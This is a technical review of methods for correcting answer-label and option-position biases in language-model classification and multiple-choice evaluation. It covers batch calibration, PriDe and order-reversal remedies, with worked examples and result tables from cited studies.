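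Guo and Yuan later compared the methods on their 45 collapsed cases. Domain-context calibration repaired 16, no more than contextual calibration did. Batch calibration rebalanced the label shares in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no information about the items after the average was removed.

To measure how much of the bias the blank inputs captured, they also divided the log-odds for the blank inputs by the average log-odds for real items in the 38 most severe cases. The blank inputs always favoured the right label but usually understated the bias. Where the ratio was below 0.55, contextual calibration never repaired the case. So a blank input can show which label is favoured and still give a poor estimate of how much to subtract.

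### When one class is rare

Guo and Yuan's test sets had equal numbers of items in each class, which suits batch calibration, but the method can fail badly when one class is rare. If the average probability of "unsafe" over a batch is 0.02, the method divides each item's probability of "unsafe" by 0.02 and its probability of "safe" by 0.98. The two results are equal when an item's probability of "unsafe" is 0.02, so the method flags every item above that.

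The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 items, ten of them unsafe, with an average of 0.02.

| Number of items | True label | Probability of "unsafe" | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | unsafe | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 190 | safe | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 800 | safe | 0.006 | 0.23 |

The uncorrected model flags only the ten unsafe items. After batch calibration, it flags 200 items, of which 5% are unsafe. Subtracting the average log-odds instead puts the cutoff at about 0.009 and flags the same 200 items.

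An average of 0.02 for "unsafe" could come from an unbiased model classifying a stream with few unsafe items, or from a model strongly biased towards "safe" classifying a balanced one. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how common the classes are, which more unlabelled data would not provide. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes another correction of this kind, gives the assumption that classes are equally common as its main limitation. It notes that earlier methods share the assumption, that it is often false in practice, and that the true shares are hard to estimate from a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test set.

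Uneven classes probably explain a loss of accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' own results. On CB, the dataset with one rare label, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 85.7% to 67.9% when the prompt contained no examples. The test set has only 56 items, so this is a difference of ten verdicts. With one example per class, batch calibration raised accuracy from 45.7% to 78.2%, so the correction can still help with uneven classes if the original bias is bad enough.

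Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. Their *AnyJev Technical Report* describes a system that takes verdicts from the first-token probabilities of open models. The system can correct these with a batch average, but they warn that this lowers accuracy when the label shares are extreme. They tried several prior corrections on 46,320 decisions, after averaging over different option orders where the order could change. Every correction lowered overall accuracy on both models they tested.

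On the 17,572 yes/no decisions, Qwen3.5-9B was right 81.4% of the time without a prior correction. A batch correction at three-quarters strength lowered this to 74.6%, and a full correction from blank inputs lowered it to 60.7%. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have scored 73.6%, so the answers were far from evenly split. This imbalance is a likely reason for the losses, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately. On three smaller tasks, the batch correction had raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

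The strength of a correction can be adjusted. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the batch term by a factor chosen on labelled data, which raised average accuracy for PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. The largest gain was on CB, from 75.0% to 83.9%.

### Balancing the average with labels

Labels offer a more direct solution. A developer who knows the true labels of some items can average the model's probabilities within each class first, and then average the class results:

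p̄(y) = (1/K) Σ (average of p(y | x) over items whose true label is ℓ)

with the sum running over the K labels ℓ. In the invented batch, the average probability of "unsafe" is 0.95 for the unsafe items and about 0.011 for the safe ones. The balanced average is 0.48, and a cutoff there flags only the ten unsafe items.

Reif and Schwartz used this average in a correction that needs no labels beyond those in the few-shot prompt. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one example from the prompt so that the model can't copy its answer, asks the model to classify it using the others, and repeats this for each example. The method then takes the balanced average of the results as the prior and divides by it in the usual way.

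They developed it because existing corrections left so much bias in their 279 tasks. Besides average probabilities, they measured the relative standard deviation of accuracy across classes, which is the spread of the class accuracies around overall accuracy, divided by overall accuracy. For example, it is 0.4 for two equally common labels with accuracies of 84% and 36%. Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more with zero or two examples in the prompt, and around 0.4 with eight.

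Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suggest that the methods fail on instruction-tuned models because placeholders and scrambled words are too unlike the inputs those models saw in training.

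With eight or 16 examples in the prompt, leave-one-out calibration beat both methods by a wide margin on performance and on both measures of bias. It performed nearly as well as fine-tuning the model on 16 examples and used much less computation, but accuracy still differed considerably between classes. With only four examples, it was often just comparable to the next best correction.

Bhatt and Ivanova used a separate calibration set instead. Their method, RBCorr, averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 labelled items, with equal numbers from each class, and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on every other item. They compared it with the older corrections on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the changes in accuracy for the base version on bAbI (yes/no questions about short stories), SNLI (entailment with three labels) and MMLU (multiple-choice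 exam questions in four subject groups).

| Dataset | Uncorrected (%) | Contextual calibration (points) | Batch calibration (points) | RBCorr (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU, STEM | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
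| MMLU, other | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

On MMLU, the model had little bias before calibration. Contextual calibration raised the total variation distance between its answers and an even split from 0.04–0.15 to 0.34–0.53, so a bad estimate of the prior did far more harm than the prior itself. The instruction-tuned version lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points. Contextual calibration improved accuracy most on SNLI, which is another reason to doubt that a blank input always fails for paired texts.

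RBCorr and batch calibration performed similarly on most datasets. This is expected, because the test sets were balanced, so a random batch was nearly balanced too. The comparison does not show how much the labels would help in a stream with a rare class, where they should matter most.

### What a balanced set costs

In a stream where 1% of items are unsafe, finding 50 unsafe items by random sampling requires labelling about 5,000 items. Bhatt and Ivanova also tried sets of 20, which worked only slightly worse on average, but finding ten unsafe items would still take about 1,000 labels. Picking items that the model scores as suspicious would require fewer labels, but it would miss the unsafe items to which the model gives low scores, which would distort the average. A developer who has labelled thousands of items could also use them to choose the threshold directly.

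Using a balanced set also makes equal shares of each verdict the target. If the verdicts should reflect a base rate of 1%, the developer has to adjust for it afterwards.

The transfer tests in the first section showed that correction terms rarely work in a new setting. The transfers between models stayed within one model family, which should have made them easier. On average across all of these, a term from another model left accuracy almost unchanged and increased the total variation distance by 0.03. A developer can still reuse the labelled items for a new model or prompt by running them again and recomputing the averages, but a new dataset needs new labels.

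### Labels of several tokens

These corrections are simplest when each label is one token, but many labels are longer. Guo and Yuan found that Qwen3.5's tokenizer splits even a short word like "toxic" into "to" and "xic". The probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this label length bias. When Llama 3.1 sorted questions by topic, it greatly overused "Health" and "Sports", the only two labels with a single token.

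The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product for a label of n tokens. But this favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose "Health" has a probability of 0.10, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.03, 0.60 and 0.99. "Health" wins if the labels are scored by product, 0.10 to 0.018, but loses if they are scored by geometric mean, 0.10 to 0.26, mostly because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &".

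Their solution, whose mixed results on DBPedia and AGNews appeared earlier, is normalised contextual calibration, which divides the item's geometric mean by the one for a blank input:

score(y) = p_norm(y | item) / p_norm(y | blank)

If the blank term is 0.04 for "Health" and 0.24 for "Business & Finance", the scores are 2.5 and 1.1, and "Health" again has the higher score. The blank term is an average over five inputs, including "N/A", a single space and "Lorem ipsum".

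Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the method on eight datasets and five models, with five examples in the prompt. For each model, its average macro-F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than that of the next best method. The gains were largest when the labels were long or numerous. On Banking77, which has 77 types of customer request, the method raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 37.8 to 59.5.

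On SST-5, which has five sentiment labels, the same model's score fell from 42.3 to 38.2. The paper's explanation is that five examples were enough to show every label, so the model needed little correction. This fits the losses on MMLU, where a correction from blank inputs also harmed a model with little bias. Normalised contextual calibration again had the highest average for every model when the prompt contained no examples.

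## Letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

Developers can avoid unequal label lengths by putting a letter in front of each option and asking the model for only the letter. The letters are single tokens and mean nothing by themselves. If each letter is correct equally often, base rates don't justify favoring any of them, so any overall preference for "A" or "C" is an error.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured this bias in 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families and in gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question instead of four. The team took a first-token readout from the open models. Because gpt-3.5-turbo returned only text, they used the first token it wrote.

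In the simplest experiment, the researchers put the correct answer to every MMLU question under the same letter. A model that chose only by the content of the options would score the same whichever letter they used. The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt contains no examples.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
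| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

With the answer options in their original order, llama-30B scores 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo. It scores 3 points above when every correct answer is moved to A, and almost 20 points below when every correct answer is moved to D. The gain at A doesn't come from extra knowledge, since a model that always answered "A" would score 100% on that version.

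Some newer models have the same weakness. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B arithmetic questions with seven options. It got 92.9% right when the answer was always A, but 74.2% when the correct letter varied at random.

### Measuring the lean

Counting how often a model picks each letter is a fair test of letter bias only if each letter is correct equally often. On 1,000 MMLU questions chosen to meet that condition, llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo picked C most often, at 32.3%.

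For ordinary test sets, Zheng and colleagues use the recall of each letter instead. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls. With n letters, recalls Rᵢ and mean recall R̄,

RStd = √( (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² )

RStd is zero when the model is equally accurate at every letter. In the original order, llama-30B had an RStd of 8.5, and its scores for A to D in the table have a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The two numbers are close because they estimate nearly the same thing. The recall for A is the model's accuracy on the questions that already had their answer at A, and the experiment measures its accuracy on all the questions after moving every answer to A.

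RStd could be misleading if the harder questions happened to have the same correct letter. To check this, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the options at random and found no consistent change in RStd.

The letters a model favoured were roughly the same across subjects but differed between models of different sizes trained on the same data, so a letter's frequency in the training text can't be the whole explanation. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 11 models in *When Benchmarks are Targets* and found differences just as irregular. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored highest when the correct answer was at A, its chat version when it was at B, and the 13-billion-parameter model when it was at C.

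Examples in the prompt can change the direction of a model's bias as well as its size. Without examples, llama-30B was biased against C on MMLU. With five examples, its RStd fell to 4.5, but it was biased towards C.

### Letter or place

In an ordinary list, A is always first and D last, so these tests can't distinguish token bias (a preference for the letter) from position bias (a preference for the place). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them in two ways.

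First, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any letter could then appear in any position, so a preference for one position would no longer favour one letter, and any remaining RStd should be token bias. Second, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. The model then had no letter to prefer, so the remaining RStd should be position bias.

The table shows the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, along with some other changes to the prompt.

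| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU (%) | Accuracy, ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (A, B, C, D) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 84.9 |
| Letters in brackets | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 82.4 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| Instruction to be fair | 6.1 | 3.9 | 66.3 | 84.2 |
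| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 3.4 | 66.8 | 84.5 |

Shuffling the option letters hardly changed RStd, but removing them nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that selection bias comes mainly from token bias and that position bias has a smaller, less regular effect.

The other models fit this conclusion less well. On MMLU, removing the letters lowered llama-30B's RStd only from 8.5 to 7.0 and raised llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. The authors suggest that in such cases the preferences for letters and for positions may partly cancel, so that removing one exposes the other. With the letters removed, the open models also no longer had to produce a letter, and the authors instead compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in RStd could come from that change.

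Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on their 11 models and judged it inconclusive. If position bias hardly mattered, RStd should have stayed about the same for each model, but the changes ranged from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 15.2. Accuracy fell for all 11.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order ("œ", "§", a Cyrillic letter and "ü"). The bias, measured by RStd on MMLU, rose for ten of the 11 models and stayed the same for the other, whereas it should have shrunk if it came only from familiarity with A, B, C and D. For the small model phi-2, RStd rose from 4.0 to 39.1 and accuracy dropped from 54.5% to 29.9%. Shuffling the rare symbols, or the texts beside them, changed the bias unpredictably, but this test used only three MMLU subjects, so some of the variation may be noise. They say they could not quantify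 how much each source contributes to the bias.

Letter bias and position bias therefore both exist, but their shares vary by model. The gpt-3.5-turbo result with shuffled letters shows that a preference for letters alone can produce a bias of the usual size. The llama-30B result shows that much of the bias can remain when the letters are removed. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) likewise found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

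For many newer models, it is still unclear whether the bias comes from the letter or its position. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers in a set of teacher-training questions and found that some models avoided D. They point out that they can't tell from this test whether those models avoided the letter or the last position.

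A developer who only wants to remove the bias may not need to know whether it comes from the letters or the positions. Moving the option texts while leaving the letters in order gives each text a new letter and a new position. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) observes that this addresses both biases at once.

### Simple remedies that did little

The instruction in the table told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them fairly. With this instruction, RStd rose slightly on both benchmarks. This is unsurprising if the bias is an additive preference, because the instruction doesn't identify the favoured letter or the size of the preference. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) also found that explicit guidance about position did not much reduce a different position effect, in which models use information better from some parts of a long prompt than from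 others. The guidance could also lower accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning by gpt-3.5-turbo reduced RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and left it about the same on ARC. Reasoning could reduce the bias by producing evidence strong enough to outweigh a fixed preference for a letter, but it apparently added little evidence on MMLU, where accuracy did not improve. This result may not apply to the many newer models that, unlike gpt-3.5-turbo, have had extensive training in reasoning.

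Removing the letters reduced the bias more but usually made the open models less accurate. Across all 20 models, average accuracy without examples fell by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the method impractical. With five examples, however, average accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points, though comparing whole option texts is still less convenient than reading one token.

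As a compromise, Alzahrani and colleagues recommend listing the options as usual but comparing the probabilities of their texts. On MMLU, this lowered RStd for nine of the 11 models but reduced every model's accuracy by between 4 and 17 points.

### Estimating the preference by reordering

A more thorough remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities each option text receives. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and five in 120. Zheng and colleagues use a version with fewer orders, called cyclic permutation, which moves every text along by one place each time and sends the last one to the front. For a four-option question, four orders are then enough for every text to appear once at every letter.

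This still multiplies the cost by four. Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), reorders only a small sample of questions and uses them to estimate the preference for each letter. It assumes that the probability of a letter has two factors:

P(letter i) = prior(i) × belief(text at i) / Z

The prior is the model's preference for the letter, including any preference for its place. The belief is how likely the model considers the text at that letter to be the right answer. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The method has five steps:

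1. Choose a random sample of questions, such as 5% of the test set, and ask each one in all n cyclic orders.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the n orders.
3. Take the exponential of these averages and rescale them to sum to one. The result is the letter prior for that question.
4. Average the letter priors of all the sampled questions.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

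The sampled questions get their answers from cyclic permutation, since the model has already seen them in every order.

Step 2 works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

average of log P(i) = log prior(i) + average of log belief − average of log Z

Each letter is paired with every text exactly once, so the average log belief is the same for all letters. Z varies between orders but is the same for all letters within an order. The letters' average log probabilities therefore differ only by their log priors, and rescaling in step 3 removes the shared constant.

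Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model's letter prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and its belief is 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y.

| Order | A before rescaling | B before rescaling | Probability of A | Probability of B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.778 | 0.222 | X |
| Y at A, X at B | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.609 | 0.391 | Y |

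The model answers "A" both times, so its verdict depends entirely on the order. The log-odds of A are ln(0.42/0.12) = 1.25 in the first order and ln(0.28/0.18) = 0.44 in the second. Their average, 0.85, equals ln(0.7/0.3), so the method recovers the prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing the second order's probabilities by this prior gives 0.609/0.7 = 0.87 for A and 0.391/0.3 = 1.30 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.4 and 0.6, and the verdict is X in both orders.

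Dividing by the prior works the same way with more options. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), which adapts PriDe to questions with several correct answers, gives an example in which a model assigns 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If the priors are 0.4 and 0.2, the corrected scores are 1.25 and 1.5, so B now ranks above A.

PriDe needs neither a blank input nor labeled data. Unlike batch calibration, it doesn't depend on how common each answer is, because the evidence cancels within each question rather than across a batch. But the developer must be able to reassign the option texts to different answer tokens, which is easy with A and B but can't be done with "safe" and "unsafe" because their meanings are fixed.

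### What the method assumes

PriDe's estimate for a single question is exact only if neither factor depends on the order of the options. Some questions violate this assumption. Alzahrani and colleagues note that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" can become confusing or false when the option texts change position. They edited such questions by hand in the three subjects they used for several reordering tests.

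Applying one average prior to the remaining questions also assumes that the preference is similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues support this by showing that the estimate hardly changed when they used between 2% and 20% of the test questions, but that only shows that the average is stable. Individual questions could still differ widely from it, and a correction based on the average would then be too strong for some and too weak for others.

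The estimated priors usually correlated strongly with the models' recall for each letter before correction, although the correlation was only moderate for a few models, including llama-2-7B.

### Cost and results

With four options and a 5% sample, the model answers 5% of the questions four times and the rest once, so PriDe requires 1.15 times as many answers as asking every question once. The table compares PriDe, on MMLU without examples, with cyclic permutation of every question, in which the model answers each question four times.

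| Model | Uncorrected, RStd | Uncorrected, accuracy (%) | PriDe, RStd | PriDe, accuracy (%) | Cyclic, RStd | Cyclic, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 46.6 |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 53.1 | 3.6 | 54.0 | 3.2 | 57.2 |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8 | 59.4 | 9.0 | 60.2 | 2.5 | 62.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 64.0 | 5.7 | 64.3 | 2.5 | 66.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 67.2 | 2.8 | 68.0 | 1.1 | 69.8 |

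PriDe removed most of the bias in llama-2-7B and llama-30B, but less than a third of the bias in llama-2-chat-70B. It slightly increased the bias in llama-2-70B, which had little to begin with.

Across the 20 models, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points with PriDe and 4.9 with cyclic permutation. Part of that difference is probably unrelated to the letters, because cyclic permutation combines four answers to each question, and averaging several attempts can improve accuracy by itself.

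PriDe had only a small effect on accuracy, but it altered 11.8% of llama-30B's verdicts. Of these, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The model had been unsure of most of the altered verdicts, as one would expect if a fixed preference matters most when the evidence is weak.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a prior estimated in one subject area works in another, using the four subject groups of MMLU plus ARC. The borrowed priors still reduced the bias, though accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were far apart, for example from the humanities to ARC. Transfer was somewhat worse with five examples in the prompt. They advise estimating the prior again when the subject changes, which takes little computation. Transfer worked better here than in Bhatt and Ivanova's study, where correction terms usually failed to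 transfer between datasets, but that study set a stricter standard and included tasks with other kinds of answers.

### When the model hides its probabilities

PriDe requires the probability of every letter, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide. Zheng and colleagues instead sampled 100 answers and used each letter's share as its probability. This estimate is rough for unlikely letters. A letter with a probability of 0.5% is missing from 100 samples about 60% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the developer has to replace the zero with some small number. Sampling many answers per question also makes the method much more expensive.

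*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns text without probabilities. A developer can take a majority vote over the answers from a few orders. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about research papers that chose D too often. Its developers asked each question in three orders and kept the original answer if all three disagreed. This corrected four of 50 test answers and introduced no new errors. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to measure the benefit precisely.

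### Results on newer models

Zhu and colleagues applied PriDe to six models from the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families on four datasets with three to ten options. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 combinations and never fell by more than 0.6 points. The gains varied widely. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 67.3% to 83.0% on questions about time in dialogues and from 42.8% to 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Gemma-2-9B gained at most 1.3 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction that helped one model will help another.

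Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested PriDe on a larger set of open models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but hardly changed how many questions got a different answer when the options changed position.

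## How often answers change and where they land

PriDe could narrow the accuracy gap between letters without making answers more stable because that gap depends both on how often a model changes its answer when the options move and on how strongly the changing answers favour particular letters. Ok and colleagues measured these two factors separately. They tested 41 open-weight checkpoints with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, counting a base model and its instruction-tuned version as two. The 12 benchmarks had two, four or ten options per question. They did not run every checkpoint on every benchmark, which left 446 combinations.

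Each question was asked in every rotation (cyclic order) of its options, and the model's answer was read from its first token. A question flips if the model doesn't choose the same text in every rotation. For example, the small model Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations of a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. Option A was "heat" in the original order, then "electrical", "solar" and "light", so the model chose a different text each time and the question flips.

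The flip rate is the share of questions whose answers change. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the answer letters. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares, so it is zero when every letter has the same share. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answers.

### Splitting a pooled score

Many bias scores pool a model's answers to all questions. A simple one, the pooled standard deviation, measures how unevenly those answers are spread over the letters. When every question is asked in every rotation, this score equals the flip rate times the positional skew.

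To see why, take a question with K options that does not flip. The chosen text visits each letter once, so the question adds one answer to every letter. Let FL be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that land on letter r. The share of all answers on that letter is then

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K)

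Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore FL times its deviation among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation scales the same way:

std(f) = FL × std(g)

The table shows two invented models, each answering 100 four-option questions in four rotations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 60 | 15 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 72, 60, 60, 48 | 27, 15, 15, 3 |
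| Positional skew | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 112, 100, 100, 88 | 112, 100, 100, 88 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The pooled counts are identical, but model X changes its answer on four times as many questions as model Y, which rarely changes its answer but strongly favours A when it does. Among the real models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had nearly the same pooled score but opposite combinations of how often answers changed and how strongly the changes favoured one option.

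The identity holds only if every text appears equally often at every letter. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead of the rotations, the pooled score typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

Accuracy splits in a similar way. A question that the model always gets right adds the same amount to its accuracy at every letter, and one it always gets wrong adds nothing. If S is the share of questions it always gets right, and h(j) is its accuracy on flipping questions when the correct text is at letter j, then

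accuracy at letter j = S + FL × h(j)

The gap between the best and worst letters is FL times the range of h, and RStd, computed over the rotations, is FL times the standard deviation of h. A remedy can therefore shrink either number by reducing flips or, as PriDe did, by making h more even.

A model with a low RStd can also flip often. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an RStd of only 0.4 on MMLU but flipped on 22.5% of the questions. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate stayed at about 54%.

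### Close calls and favoured letters

Across the 446 combinations, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a question whose answer flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations. The flip rate therefore can't exceed K times the error rate. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But this limit has no effect on four-option questions when accuracy is 75% or less, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

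Answers also flipped more often on close calls. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options in the original order. In the median combination, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every rotation, so accuracy can't fully explain this either. The log-odds model from the first section would predict more flips on close calls.

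The skew had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at −0.33, and followed the letter prior instead. Ok and colleagues estimated each prior with PriDe on 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. On four-option benchmarks, the answers that changed leaned towards letters with high priors. The median cosine similarity between the skew and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers shuffled the letters of the prior, the median was −0.10.

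Dividing the models' probabilities by the real prior lowered the skew by about 36% and the flip rate by 2%. Dividing by the shuffled prior raised the skew by about 34% and the flip rate by 7%.

This experiment is fairly direct evidence that letter preferences produce much of the skew. The evidence about flips is weaker because it is correlational. The identity is only arithmetic, so it can't explain either factor. Ok and colleagues leave open what happens inside a model when its answer changes.

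Damage to a model's weights can increase both kinds of instability. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B from 16 bits to 4, a common way to save memory. The share of pairs of orders that gave different answers rose from 42% to 64%, and the total variation distance between the model's letter shares and an even split rose from 0.15 to 0.53. These measures differ slightly from those of Ok and colleagues, so the numbers aren't comparable. Random noise of the same strength gave distances of 0.15 and 0.37 in two trials, so it is unclear whether rounding is worse than other errors of that size. The larger Qwen3-1.7B changed much less.

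### Correcting the prior or reversing the order

Ok and colleagues compared prior correction with a remedy from *Unveiling Selection Biases*, which they call the reversal product. The developer asks each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option text and chooses the text with the largest product. In that paper's tests, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six benchmarks.

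Ok and colleagues measured flips after this remedy by pairing every rotation with its reverse, which again gave one final answer per rotation. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order by accuracy on a benchmark depends on the rotation.

| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Rank reversals (% of pairs) | Accuracy (points) | Same wrong option in every rotation (points) |
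|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

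The first three remedies did about equally well on the accuracy gap, but only the reversal product made answers much more stable, and only it reduced the number of rank reversals.

The table shows zero for PriDe, but 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Among the questions that had flipped before, the share of answers on the letter with the highest prior fell from 35% to 23%. PriDe's main effect was therefore to move the unstable answers to other letters. It applies one average prior to every question, and Ok and colleagues did not determine how much of the remaining instability comes from that.

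The correct answers in any one rotation are spread over all the letters, which is probably why the rankings did not improve. A preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others, so removing it changes a model's total accuracy very little. The accuracy gap between letters, by contrast, is measured between extreme cases in which every correct answer is at the same letter.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning made answers change less often when the options were reordered, but did not improve a measure that compares how often the model chose each letter overall with how often that letter was correct.

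### Which preferences a reversal cancels

Reversing the order of four options swaps the texts at A and D and the texts at B and C. Multiplying each text's probabilities from the two orders adds their logarithms, so the total includes the preferences for both letters the text appeared under. The table gives four possible preferences, in arbitrary log units, and the average that remains for each pair of letters.

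| Preference | A | B | C | D | Left at A and D | Left at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| A only | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The steady decline and the alternating preference cancel completely, but the preference for outer letters is unchanged. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D.

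Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of these kinds to the models' scores on MMLU. Declining and alternating preferences changed none of the reversal product's answers, but the reversal product removed almost none of a preference for outer letters. PriDe, with its prior re-estimated, largely removed every shape of preference they tried.

On four-option benchmarks, the part of the models' own preferences that survives a reversal had on average about half the standard deviation of the whole preference. This helps explain why the reversal product reduced the skew by only 24%, and why correcting the prior first reduced it further. Using both remedies gave the smallest accuracy gaps, but rank reversals stayed at the same level as with the reversal product alone.

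### Stable but wrong answers

The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions on which models chose the same wrong option in every rotation. Both can rise together because a model that is right on a question in one rotation out of four gains three right answers if it settles on the correct option and loses one if it settles on a wrong option.

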